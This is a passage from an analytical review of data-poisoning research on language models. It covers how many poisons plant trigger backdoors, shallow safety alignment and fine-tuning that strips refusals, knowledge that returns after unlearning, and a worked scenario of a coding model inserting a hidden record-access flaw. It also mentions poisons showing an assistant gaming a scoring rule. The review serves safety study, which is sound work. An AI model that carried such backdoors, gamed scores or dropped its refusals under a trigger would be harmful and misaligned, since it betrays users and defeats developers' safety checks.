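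The same can happen with behaviour less harmless than using German or old bird names. In another experiment, the poisons showed an assistant gaming the scoring rule of a small task under a system prompt that asked only for a passing grade. Developers sometimes use such prompts during training so that a model ties bad behaviour to the explicit request and behaves well without it. After training on the poisons alone, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about as often as before, roughly 7% of the time. When clean examples under an ordinary prompt made up 80% of the dataset, the rate rose to 15.7% under the passing-grade prompt but did not change under the ordinary one. The increase is modest, and the dataset had only 970 examples, but a developer who tested a model trained only on the poisons would have missed it.

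The Llama experiment included a contrast of this kind by matching every poison with a refusal of a harmful question that lacked the trigger. The refusals pushed the model to rely on the trigger rather than on the harmfulness of the request. This design is reasonable because real safety training contains many refusals, but the resulting poison count applies to poisons accompanied by refusals. Souly and colleagues did not vary the number of poisons and refusals separately. Without refusals in the dataset, an attacker might need a different number of poisons, or might end up with a model that complies with harmful requests whether or not the trigger is present.

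### Which doses can be compared

The doses for German show how far a number can move while the behaviour stays the same.

| Model and training | Target behaviour | Poisons | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, highest learning-rate setting | German | 20 | Over 80% success |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, usual setting | German | 50 to 90 | Over 80% success |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, lowest setting | German | 90 | Over 80% success |
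| Pythia 6.9B, batches made up entirely of poisons | German | About 4,096 | High success |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Harmful compliance | 100 | 96% success in one model |

The safest comparisons are within one experiment, where only the amount of clean data changes. They support the claim that the dose grows little for two behaviours and three models, except in attacks at the end of fine-tuning. Comparisons between rows of the table are much weaker. The doses of 100 for harmful compliance and 50 and 4,096 for German don't show which behaviour is harder to plant. The learning rate alone changes the dose by a factor of 4.5, so a gap of that size between two fine-tuning studies is not evidence of a difference between the behaviours. The gibberish dose is even harder to compare because it has no attack success rate.

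GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model that received both attacks, but the attacks used different clean data, and only the harmful-compliance runs included matched refusals. A fair comparison would change only the target behaviour and keep the model, learning rate, batches, clean data and required success rate fixed.

Poisoning without a trigger belongs in a separate category. The attack in *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, depended on the poisoned share of the data, not the number of poisons. One commenter suggested that this is because the attack aimed to change the model's behaviour everywhere, so every clean example trained the model against it. When an attack uses a rare trigger, clean examples almost never contain the trigger and so do little to counteract the attack. This explanation fits the flat doses for German and harmful compliance,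 and in homeopathic learning the clean examples even help the attacker. It does not explain why a long run of harmless fine-tuning without the trigger removed the backdoor from Llama. To interpret a dose, readers therefore need the size of the dataset if the attack changes behaviour broadly, and the training setup and the order of the data if it plants a backdoor.

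## Is safety training so shallow that a few examples undo it?

A few tens of poisons can make a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests. That supports the unlocking account only if safety training leaves the ability to answer such requests in place. According to the shallow alignment claim, it does, because safety training mainly changes the first few words of a response, and if those words don't refuse, the rest of a harmful answer is about as likely as it was before safety training.

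### An older claim about post-training

The claim grew out of the superficial alignment hypothesis, a broader claim that post-training mostly teaches a model which style and format to use with people. *LIMA* (2023) proposed the hypothesis in this form, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues later set out to make it precise. The evidence in *LIMA* was a pretrained model that became a passable assistant after fine-tuning on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Judges tended to prefer its answers to those of Alpaca 65B, which had trained on 52 times as much data, and found them at least as good as those of Google's Bard 58% of the time. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

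*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) checked each token in a post-trained Llama-2 model's responses to see how highly the pretrained version ranked it among likely next tokens. A top-ranked token is one the pretrained model would have favoured anyway. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) reported in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that the differences between the two models faded as a response went on. They then asked whether the same was true of safety training.

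### Where safety training changes a response

Qi and colleagues compared the pretrained and safety-trained versions of two 7-billion-parameter models, Meta's Llama-2 and Google's Gemma. They had a jailbroken GPT-3.5-turbo answer 330 harmful requests. Both versions of each model then read these answers token by token, and at every position the team measured how much their predictions for the next token differed. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

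D = Σ P_safe(v) · ln( P_safe(v) / P_base(v) ),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safety-trained model starts with a refusal 96% of the time and the pretrained model 5% of the time. Counting only refusal and non-refusal, D is about 2.7. If the two models later give some token probabilities of 90% and 88%, D is about 0.002. In both model families the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer.

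That pattern is enough to make a model look safe. The probability of a whole harmful answer is

P(answer) = P(first token) × P(rest of the answer | first token),

so driving the first factor towards zero suppresses the answer even if the second factor doesn't change at all. The safety-trained Llama opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful requests.

A few opening words were usually enough to make the pretrained models refuse. Without them, the pretrained Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests and the pretrained Gemma to 85.4%. When Qi and colleagues started each response with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Refusing is therefore a latent capability too. In the mixture picture, a pretrained model has already learned both to refuse and to comply, and safety training can shift the weight between them by changing only the opening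 words.

The reverse also worked, but less completely. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama continued with harmful content 42.1% of the time, and 57.0% of the time when they supplied 40. Even then, the model avoided a harmful answer 43% of the time, so its safety training had some effect beyond the opening of the answer.

Qi and colleagues trace the shallowness to the training data. People who write example refusals don't begin them with half of a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training has little harmful text to penalise later in the response. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds an explanation based on how models learn. A language model tends to continue a text consistently with what it has already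 written, so once training has fixed the opening, the rest of the refusal follows with little further change. The same analysis suggests that safety training is vulnerable to more than attacks on the opening words.

### What a hundred examples change

Qi and colleagues next fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. The rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six, when the model had seen each example only three or four times. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) cites earlier work showing that as few as 10 examples can push the rate above 90%, and notes that the models keep their general language abilities while losing their refusals.

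The first few tokens also changed most during fine-tuning. The training loss on an answer is the sum of −ln p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gives to each token. A compliant opening with a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the loss, while a later token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.7. Fine-tuning therefore pushes hardest on the words that safety training had made unlikely. The measured losses and gradients followed this pattern.

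Even harmless data can have the same effect. Fine-tuning the safety-trained Llama to summarise everyday dialogues raised its rate of harmful answers to 23.4%, and nearly all of the increase came in the first ten updates. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to open ordinary answers with a cheerful stock phrase. The summaries had no such opening, so training would have changed the opening tokens a lot and disturbed the refusals too. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) discusses a similar loss of safety after training on reasoning data. Dialogue summaries can't teach a model how to answer harmful requests, so these results are better evidence of a latent capability than any attack that uses harmful answers.

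A further experiment tested whether the opening tokens are where an attack does its work. Qi and colleagues changed the fine-tuning objective so that the usual update for each token is multiplied by

w = 2 / (1 + e^(βr)),

where r is how far fine-tuning has already raised the token's log-probability and β sets the strictness. They used a β of 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become about 7.4 times as likely (r = 2), w is 0.04 in the second to fifth positions and 0.90 later on. The opening can barely move, while the rest of the answer trains almost normally.

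They tried this against a backdoor made from 100 poisons and 100 matching refusals. Under ordinary fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 90.9% in Llama and 82.3% in Gemma. The constrained objective reduced these rates to 10.9% and 1.9%, and both models still learned harmless tasks about as well as before, apart from a modest loss for Llama on school mathematics. Applying the weak constraint to every token left Llama's rate at 74.4%, so most of the protection came from constraining the opening more strongly. This shows that the attack has to change the opening to succeed, but other changes could go unnoticed, because a model that still opens with a refusal will usually look safe whatever has happened to its later predictions.

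These results don't establish how many poisons an attack needs. The team tried only one quantity, 100, and didn't look for the smallest that would work. In the earlier work, 10 examples removed refusals everywhere, but the model had no trigger to learn, so that result is little evidence of how many a backdoor needs.

### Does deeper safety training raise the cost?

If shallow training is why refusals are so easy to remove, deeper training should make them harder to remove. Qi and colleagues trained the safety-trained Llama on responses to 256 harmful requests. The responses begin with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then turn into a refusal. After this training, the model's predictions differed from the pretrained model's much further into harmful answers than before. Qi and colleagues compared this model with the original under several conditions.

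| What happens to the model | Harmful answers, original | Harmful answers, deepened |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers supply 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Researchers supply 40 tokens of a harmful answer | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Fine-tuning on harmless dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Backdoor from 100 poisons, trigger present | 90.9% | 80.0% |

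Deeper training stopped almost all attacks through the opening words and prevented most of the accidental damage, but it did little against the backdoor. When the team repeated the backdoor runs with a learning rate that started low and rose over the first ten updates, the backdoor worked slightly better on the deepened model than on the original, at 83.6% against 80.5%. The deepened model might need more poisons than the original, say 60 instead of 20, but a test with 100 would miss the difference. The researchers added the new examples to a finished model, and including them in safety training from the start might work better.

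Qi and colleagues studied models released in 2023 and early 2024. More recent work mostly keeps their diagnosis and tries to fix the problem. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still calls current safety training shallow, although it cites Qi and colleagues for this. It trains a model to assess the conversation before deciding whether to answer, which spreads the effect of training across the assessment. Overwriting the decision still changes how safe the reply is, so the reply still depends on a short piece of text, even if it is no longer the first few words.

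*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much less likely safety training makes each token of an unsafe response. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction in log-probability was 3.3 with the comparison method and 9.0 with the paper's own method. With natural logarithms, a typical token was about 27 times less likely than in the unaligned model under the first method and about 8,000 times less likely under the second. Even the comparison method therefore had an effect deep in the response. Li and Kim (2025), in *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, have the model reassess the request and its own answer at the steps where this is needed, and report much better resilience to adversarial attacks.

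These gains mostly concern attacks on a model whose parameters stay fixed. Poisoning changes the parameters, and against it the fine-tuning method may matter more than the depth of earlier safety training. In the Llama-2 experiments, constraining the opening tokens during fine-tuning cut the backdoor's success rate to 10.9%, while deeper safety training cut it only to 80.0%. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), which focuses on models that write code, also changes fine-tuning, adding a term to the training objective that reinforces refusals.

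That method relies on a distinction between recognising harm and refusing because of it. A model's internal activations can contain information about the harmfulness of a request even as the model answers it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found such information far into a response by inserting, partway through, the marker tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. The activations at those tokens cleanly separate harmful responses from harmless ones, and the signal grows stronger as the response gets longer. The shallow part is therefore the influence of this recognition on what the model writes. A poison only has to weaken the connection between recognising harm and refusing, which is a smaller change than removing the recognition itself.

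### Gains that continue past a hundred examples

The broader hypothesis has fared less well than the claim about refusals. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned pretrained Llama and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. Scores kept rising as a power law,

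P ∝ D^(1/b),

where P is the score, D is the number of examples and b is a constant for the model and task. For mathematics and multi-step questions, the team also sorted the wrong answers by type of error. Mistakes in format had almost stopped falling after 100 examples, while mistakes in reasoning continued to decline.

They also compared two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, one trained on the 1,000 general examples from LIMA and the other on 1,000 math problems. The LIMA-trained model solved 14.7% of new math problems, and the math-trained model solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o judged which answers were better, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's 84.4% of the time and the math-trained model's 0.24% of the time. Preference ratings were the kind of evidence that had supported the original hypothesis, but answers can evidently get high ratings for their style even when they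 are wrong.

Continued improvement doesn't prove that the later examples taught a new skill. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that critics such as Raghavendra and colleagues assume a latent ability should reach its ceiling after very little data. Their own version of the hypothesis requires only that a short program can bring the model to a high score on many difficult tasks, and longer programs may do better. The two positions are compatible. A thousand school problems can hardly teach arithmetic from nothing, so much of the early gain is probably unlocking, while later gains may combine more reliable use of old abilities with some new learning. LIMA's wording is too strong if it means that a small set of examples brings out everything a model could learn in post-training.

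The number of poisons an attack needs depends on whether the target behaviour is closer to format or to reasoning. Refusal is close to format, since a short opening phrase largely determines whether the model refuses, and about a hundred examples are enough to reverse it. If a target behaviour instead improves along a power law, the dose depends on how well the attacker needs the model to perform it. Rearranging the formula gives D ∝ P^b, where D is the number of examples and P is the score. If b were 4, for example, doubling the score would take 2⁴ = 16 times as many examples.

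Shallow alignment therefore explains why a few examples can make a model comply with harmful requests, but the explanation covers only abilities the model already has from pretraining. If a model lacks the expertise to answer a request, removing the refusal produces a confident bad answer. Refusals can also be shallow in a model that can't write code with a well-hidden flaw or pursue a hidden objective over a long task. Those abilities depend on pretraining and later skill training, and measuring refusals doesn't show whether a model has them.

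### The same poison before and after safety training

Whether harmful compliance is latent also depends on when the poisoning happens. A safety-trained assistant can comply but refuses by default, so its compliance is latent. In a pretrained model, compliance is closer to the default, as the rates of 68.6% and 85.4% show. A compliance poison in pretraining therefore pairs the trigger with something the model would probably have done anyway. Training then does little to link compliance to the trigger, because harmful text in the clean data also continues as harmful text without it. The refusals that would provide a contrast appear only later, in safety training.

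Language switching is different in this respect, because clean English documents almost never turn into German partway through and so provide a contrast from the start.

A toy calculation shows how much the timing could matter. The earlier one assumed that every poison adds the same amount to the log-odds of the target behaviour. In actual training, a poison has less effect the more strongly the model already expects the behaviour. When the loss is −ln p, the push on the log-odds is proportional to 1 − p, so a model that already complies 99% of the time learns almost nothing from one more example of compliance. If each poison moves the log-odds z by η(1 − p), where η is a constant step size, raising z from z₁ to z₂ takes approximately

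number of poisons = (1/η) · [ (z₂ − z₁) + e^(z₂) − e^(z₁) ].

Llama-2 complies with 68.6% of harmful requests before safety training and 1.5% after it, a drop in log-odds of 4.96, from 0.78 to −4.18. For a model like this, we assume that the drop is the same with or without the trigger, and that the attacker wants the finished model to comply with 80% of triggered requests, a log-odds of 1.39.

An attacker who poisons the finished assistant has to raise the log-odds of complying when the trigger is present from −4.18 to 1.39, which takes about 9.6/η poisons according to the formula. An attacker who poisons pretraining has to raise them from 0.78 to 6.35, or 99.8% compliance, because safety training will later lower them by 4.96. That takes about 576/η poisons. Both attackers need the same rise of 5.57, but the one who poisons pretraining needs about 60 times as many poisons, because most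 of them repeat what the model already does.

A test before safety training would not reveal the shortfall either. If the trigger had raised compliance to 95% by the end of pretraining, the backdoor would look strong, but only about 12% of triggered requests would succeed after safety training.

The factor of 60 depends heavily on the assumption that safety training affects triggered and untriggered requests equally, and it isn't an estimate for any real system. Safety data almost never contains the attacker's trigger, so if the model has come to treat triggered text as a separate kind of document, refusals learned from ordinary requests may carry over to it only weakly. The attacker would then need far fewer poisons. If the refusals carry over fully, a number of poisons that is more than enough in fine-tuning could fail in pretraining. Experiments so far tend to support the second possibility,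 since Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which jailbreak backdoors planted in pretraining mostly did not survive post-training.

Directly measuring how many poisons an attack needs during pretraining would take a lot of compute, because each number tested would need its own full run of pretraining and safety training. A few tens of poisons were enough to make Llama comply with harmful requests, but that result applies only to an assistant that had already learned to refuse.

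## How much data does it take to teach a model something new?

About a hundred examples can get a model to answer a question it had refused, if it already knows the answer. Measuring how many more it takes when the model doesn't know the answer requires two models that differ only in whether they learned the material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) came close to building such a pair in *Deep Ignorance*.

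### Never learned, or made to forget

The team pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. It trained one on the full corpus and removed documents on hazardous biology from the data for the others. The strictest filter dropped any document containing two or more terms from a list of about 6,000 technical keywords, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The team also suppressed the same knowledge in copies of the unfiltered model after training. Their main method was circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activations when it processes text from the unwanted domain.

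The test of this knowledge used multiple-choice questions that serve as a relatively harmless stand-in for dangerous expertise, leaving out those that other models could answer from the options alone. The unfiltered model got 43% right and the filtered models got about 34%, while random guessing would get 25%. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance. On unrelated subjects, the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one.

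O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on text from the removed domain. The filtered models still resisted this attack when it ended, after 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The team reports that they were more than ten times as resistant as the suppressed models, which implies that suppression failed within about 1,000 steps and 30 million tokens. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text also quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. That text could hardly have taught the missing biology, so the suppressed models must still have had that knowledge.

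This is nearly the experiment needed to test the unlocking hypothesis, because the models share an architecture and a training budget and face the same attack. But the attack was not poisoning, since the models had no trigger to learn and trained twice on about 80,000 distinct examples of concentrated domain text, with no clean data mixed in. The experiment therefore compares how much data it takes to teach a body of knowledge with how much it takes to unlock it, but doesn't measure what it takes to link either to a trigger.

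Filtering gave much less protection against harmful compliance. O'Brien and colleagues tested two smaller models from another project, one of them pretrained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. After five passes over 3,900 examples of compliance, the filtered model resisted only slightly better than the unfiltered one. They suggest that filtering works against precise knowledge, which comes from a small subset of documents, but not against tendencies such as toxicity or attempted compliance, which don't require it. The hypothesis would predict this, since a model can learn to be obliging from almost any text.

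### Is missing knowledge really the cause?

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argue that the filtered model may learn more slowly because of the numerical form of its weights, not because it lacks knowledge. When they changed that form without changing the model's outputs, the filtered model nearly matched the unfiltered one on the questions it was trained on. On new questions it scored 54%, against 60% for the unfiltered model and 45% for the filtered model in its original form. This change therefore closed much of the gap, though perhaps not all of it. The runs lasted only 293 updates and compared filtered with unfiltered models, so the results don't explain why suppressed knowledge returned after training on Wikipedia.

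The other challenge comes from medicine. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, and report a 7,000-fold slowdown, measured in compute, on medical text for their largest models. That suggests the filtered models had learned very little about medicine. But Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found that filtered models with about a billion parameters needed fine-tuning on only a small number of tokens of medical text to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model does.

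| Treatment | Medical tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Medical documents filtered out | 100,000 |
| Filtered, then suppressed after pretraining | 150,000 |
| Medical tokens filtered out | 230,000 |
| Filtered, and suppressed throughout pretraining | 2,090,000 |

A filtered model thus caught up after 100,000 tokens, about a three-thousandth of what the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted. The two results were measured differently, however. Predicting medical text depends partly on vocabulary and style, which a model can learn long before it can answer hard questions. The medical filter also left 80% of the corpus in place, including much of the biology that medicine builds on.

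The last row is harder to reconcile with a simple split between latent and missing abilities. For that model, every fiftieth pretraining step was followed by an update that made it worse at predicting medical text. It then needed more medical text than the filtered model, which had only missed the medical documents during pretraining. The gap grew with model size, from 3 times as much text at 113 million parameters to 20 times as much at about a billion. The amount of data needed to teach a model therefore depends on how readily the model learns, as well as on what it has already seen.

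### Knowledge that comes back

Unlearning researchers try to remove specific knowledge from a trained model. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) states that the resulting model should behave like one retrained without the unwanted data, and that fine-tuning on harmless text should not bring the knowledge back. In practice, such fine-tuning often restores it.

The clearest evidence that training can unlock knowledge a model already has comes from removed facts that return even though the new training data doesn't contain them. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), models trained on part of the removed material produced keywords that appeared nowhere in that part. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) retrained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 10% or 30% of the removed facts and tested it on the others, and much of the missing knowledge returned. Learning one person's birthplace can't reveal another's,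 so the model can't have learned the recovered facts from the retraining data.

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), unlearning cut a 6-billion-parameter model's score on the removed material from 78.90 to almost nothing. Jailbreaks, other prompting attacks and worked examples in the prompt did not raise the score, but relearning brought it back to 78.21. *BLUR* (2025) found that relearning works better when its data overlaps more with the removed material. A survey, *SoK* (2025), concludes that current unlearning methods tend to hide knowledge rather than erase it.

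An attacker could therefore need far fewer poisons to restore a behaviour that a developer has tried to make a model unlearn than to plant one the model never had. Restoring an unlearned behaviour with few poisons would give little evidence of how easily poisons can teach a new one.

### Removing refusals and raising skill

In August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone could make gpt-oss, an open-weight model the company was about to release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), they assumed an attacker with machine learning expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general science questions. They then trained it separately to become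 as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

In biology, scores rose substantially on several tests. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the removal of refusals and to web browsing, although some came from greater ability. On one test, the released model had scored zero only because it refused to answer. The model still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training on data made for that purpose.

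Cybersecurity tasks are a cleaner test of skill because the original model never refused them. The team trained it on 264 competition-style hacking exercises. On harder exercises kept for testing, the improvement was within the margin of error. In simulated networks that required a long sequence of steps, every version scored zero unless it got hints. Most failures were general, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too early, and training on a few hundred exercises did little to reduce them.

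The study doesn't report how many examples or steps it took to remove the refusals, so we can't use it to estimate the amount of data needed. Gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, which may have left less room for improvement than in an earlier-stage model. Even so, the same team, using the same tools, removed the refusals almost completely but barely changed the hacking scores.

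### How often a model has to see a fact

New facts are easier to study than hacking because an experimenter can invent them and count how often the model sees each one. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) sorted facts by whether a model already knew them, then fine-tuned it on an equal mixture of known and unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts substantially more slowly, and as it eventually learned them, it became more likely to answer other questions falsely. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites later work in which newly learned answers became more likely even in irrelevant contexts. A poison that teaches a new fact could therefore also affect answers unrelated to the trigger.

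Models also forget during pretraining. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, found that each time a model sees a fact, it assigns that fact a somewhat higher probability, then forgets it along a power law as training continues. Models forgot faster when the training data contained duplicates.

A toy calculation shows what this could do to dose growth. Suppose that each exposure adds one unit to a fact's log-probability, and that a share s^(−a) of the gain is left s steps later. With n exposures spread evenly over T steps, the total left at the end is about

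n · T^(−a) / (1 − a),

so keeping it at a fixed level requires n to grow in proportion to T^a. If a is 0.2, an invented value, a fourfold longer training run takes 1.3 times as many exposures and a thousandfold longer one takes about 4 times as many. The dose grows, but far more slowly than the corpus. When Souly and colleagues held model size fixed, they varied the clean data by only a factor of four, and growth of 30% would have been hard to see with doses of 100, 250 and 500.

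Estimates of how many exposures a fact needs depend on what the experiment measures. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed models each invented fact 1,000 times and found that they could store about 2 bits per parameter. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) also found that storage grows in proportion to model size, and that the amount stored levels off at about 1,000 passes over the data. These experiments filled models close to their limits, so 1,000 is not the minimum for a single fact. Capacity doesn't limit most attackers. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, and a thousand facts of 50 bits each would take up only 50,000 bits.

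### When a small source is not learned at all

Those storage experiments trained models on facts alone, whereas a poisoned corpus is almost entirely other text. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on ordinary web text mixed with biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. The researchers counted a fact as known if the model could complete a sentence stating it, such as one giving a person's birth city.

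A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing from 320,000 biographies when they made up 25% of the data or less. Above 30%, accuracy began to climb. Training longer did not compensate for a low share. At 20%, accuracy stayed near zero even after the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times, three times as often as in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. At a fixed share, accuracy also jumped as model size increased.

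Gu and colleagues explain the jump as competition for limited capacity. Storing one more bit about a fact lowers the average training loss by f, the frequency with which that fact appears. Storing one more bit about the web text lowers the loss by an amount that shrinks as the model gets larger, because the most useful regularities come first. If the loss on web text follows a power law C + A·M^(−α) in the model's capacity M, the model gains from storing the fact only if

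f > A · α · M^(−α−1).

Below this threshold, the model's capacity is better used for web text, however long training lasts. Measurements on synthetic biographies gave an exponent of 1.15 for model size, close to the theory's prediction of 1.28. In three families of released models, larger models could also answer questions about less popular topics, with popularity roughly measured by Wikipedia page views. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) likewise reports that factual recall depends on model size and topic frequency.

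Learning here depends on how often each fact appears, not on the size of the source. A 410-million-parameter model was learning almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies. Gu and colleagues discarded three quarters of them but kept the total share of biographies in the training data the same, so each remaining one appeared four times as often. The model then knew 23.5% of the original facts, which was nearly all of those it had been shown.

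This complicates the claim that doses stay fixed. If a fact must exceed a certain frequency, the number of exposures it needs is that frequency multiplied by the size of the corpus. For a given model, ten times the clean data means ten times the dose, which is the older assumption about poisoning. But if the developer also makes the model ten times larger, the required frequency falls by a factor of 10^1.15, or about 14, and the dose drops by 30%. A comparison across model sizes, where larger models also get more text, could therefore hide the effect of dilution by clean data.

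A rough extrapolation suggests that the growth would matter mainly in long training runs. The 70-million-parameter model began to learn at about 300 exposures per biography in 32 billion tokens. With the measured exponent, a model 100 times larger would need about 1.5 exposures in the same amount of text. Over 140 billion tokens it would need six or seven, too few to be the main obstacle. But many developers train models of that size for much longer, and at 14 trillion tokens the threshold would be about 650. These figures extrapolate far beyond a small experiment, and the theory assumes that the model has trained long enough to make the best use of its capacity.

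The gibberish runs at fixed model size showed no such growth. One likely reason is that a rule for producing gibberish takes few bits to store and improves the prediction of hundreds of tokens in every poison. A memorized birth date saves only about as many bits each time it appears as it takes to store, so it has to appear more often to justify the space.

### A fact, a body of facts and a procedure

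Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model needs 200 exposures to learn a fact. Teaching it one new fact then takes 200 poisons, close to the number needed for the gibberish attack. Teaching it a thousand unrelated facts, with ten in each poison, takes 20,000. Learning one of these facts doesn't help the model learn another, so the number of poisons per fact doesn't fall as facts are added, and half the poisons would teach roughly half the facts or fewer. Teaching many false or missing claims about a single subject would take fewer poisons if some of the claims followed from others.

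A procedure is different because every example can be a new case of the same rule. Gu and colleagues also taught models to calculate the slope of a line through two points, with each coordinate a whole number from 0 to 99. There are 99 million such questions, too many for a model to memorise, but a model that has learned the rule can answer them all. Here too, performance jumped from near zero once the examples were frequent enough or the model was large enough. Gu and colleagues expect that, in mixed real-world data, different facts and procedures would have different thresholds, so the overall score might rise smoothly.

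| What the model lacks | What another poison adds | What mainly sets the dose |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | Another exposure to that fact | Exposures needed per fact |
| A body of facts | Exposure to a few of the facts | Number of facts, and exposures needed for each |
| A procedure | A new case of the same rule | How many of the steps the model can already do |

Because of the last entry, procedures are the hardest to predict. A model that can already subtract and divide only has to learn to combine the two to find a slope, while one that can't do arithmetic has to learn nearly everything. By the time an attacker's poisons matter, the clean data may have taught most of the steps, so a behaviour that looks new could be mostly latent. In the hacking exercises, by contrast, the model knew the individual techniques well enough to solve easier problems but lacked the persistence and planning to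 combine them.

An attacker may also be able to avoid teaching the model the knowledge it lacks. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, their filtered models answered questions about the removed domain well, because they could still read and apply a text. An agent with a search tool can find such a passage itself. For knowledge that is easy to find online, the poisons might only have to make the model search for it when the trigger appears.

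## Is writing subtly flawed but working code a new skill?

Planting a hidden flaw in a program takes several steps, and a coding model may already be able to do most of them. Suppose a programmer at a clinic asks a model for a page where patients can move their appointments, and an attacker wants the page to let one patient open another's records. The model has to write a working page, or the programmer will reject it. It also has to come up with a kind of flaw that exposes records and find a place for it in the clinic's software, where existing code may already check who is asking. The result has to look like ordinary code, and the model has to include the flaw only when the trigger is present.

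Coding models can already write working pages, and the poisons in any backdoor must teach the model to link the behaviour to the trigger. The dispute is over whether the poisons must also teach it what flaws exist, how to fit them to a program and how to keep them inconspicuous.

### Flaws that models write without any attack

In 2021, Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, on tasks built around well-known security weaknesses. A large share of its completions were vulnerable, according to the review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026). Later models still make such mistakes. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested seven models on 500 prompts each and found flaws in 48.4% of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of them, and 62.4% of those from GPT-4o, the worst. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a test in which 45% of samples failed and newer and larger models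 did no better.

These rates depend heavily on the prompts and on what counts as a flaw. In *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), at least 73% of the snippets from seven older tools, again including GPT-4o, were vulnerable, on 81 prompts covering some of the most dangerous known weaknesses. A survey of 7,703 AI-attributed files in public repositories, which *Securing AI-Generated Code* also cites, found a recognised weakness in 12.1% of them. The rate is lower still for a single named flaw. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an openly released coding model, fill in missing functions in real scripts that were otherwise secure. They looked for one type of flaw at a time and found it in about 5% of completions or fewer. A rate like this is the starting point for an attacker who wants a particular flaw.

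Frequent accidental flaws don't prove a latent skill either. A model can leave out a safety check because much of the public code it learned from does, without representing that the check matters. In the mixture picture, it has learned to write like both careful and careless programmers, and poisons could shift the weight towards the careless ones when the trigger appears. That would be unlocking, but the flaws would be random rather than chosen by the attacker.

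Other evidence suggests that models have learned more about flaws than their default output shows. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites early work in which ChatGPT could identify potential vulnerabilities yet often wrote code that was open to attack. *SecureForge* (2026) reports that frontier models write insecure code even when the prompt asks for secure code, but that a better system prompt cuts the rate of weaknesses by up to 48%. A system prompt can hardly teach a model much about security, so part of the insecurity must come from the model's default behavior.

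Models can also write flawed code on request. Tran and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Coder write the many vulnerable scripts they needed for their attack, then used it as the main model they poisoned. Like GPT-3.5-turbo translating its own German answers, this is evidence that the model could produce the target behaviour before the attack. The evidence is a little weaker here because the researchers checked every script with an automated scanner and asked again when one failed the check, so the training data was better than the model's average attempt.

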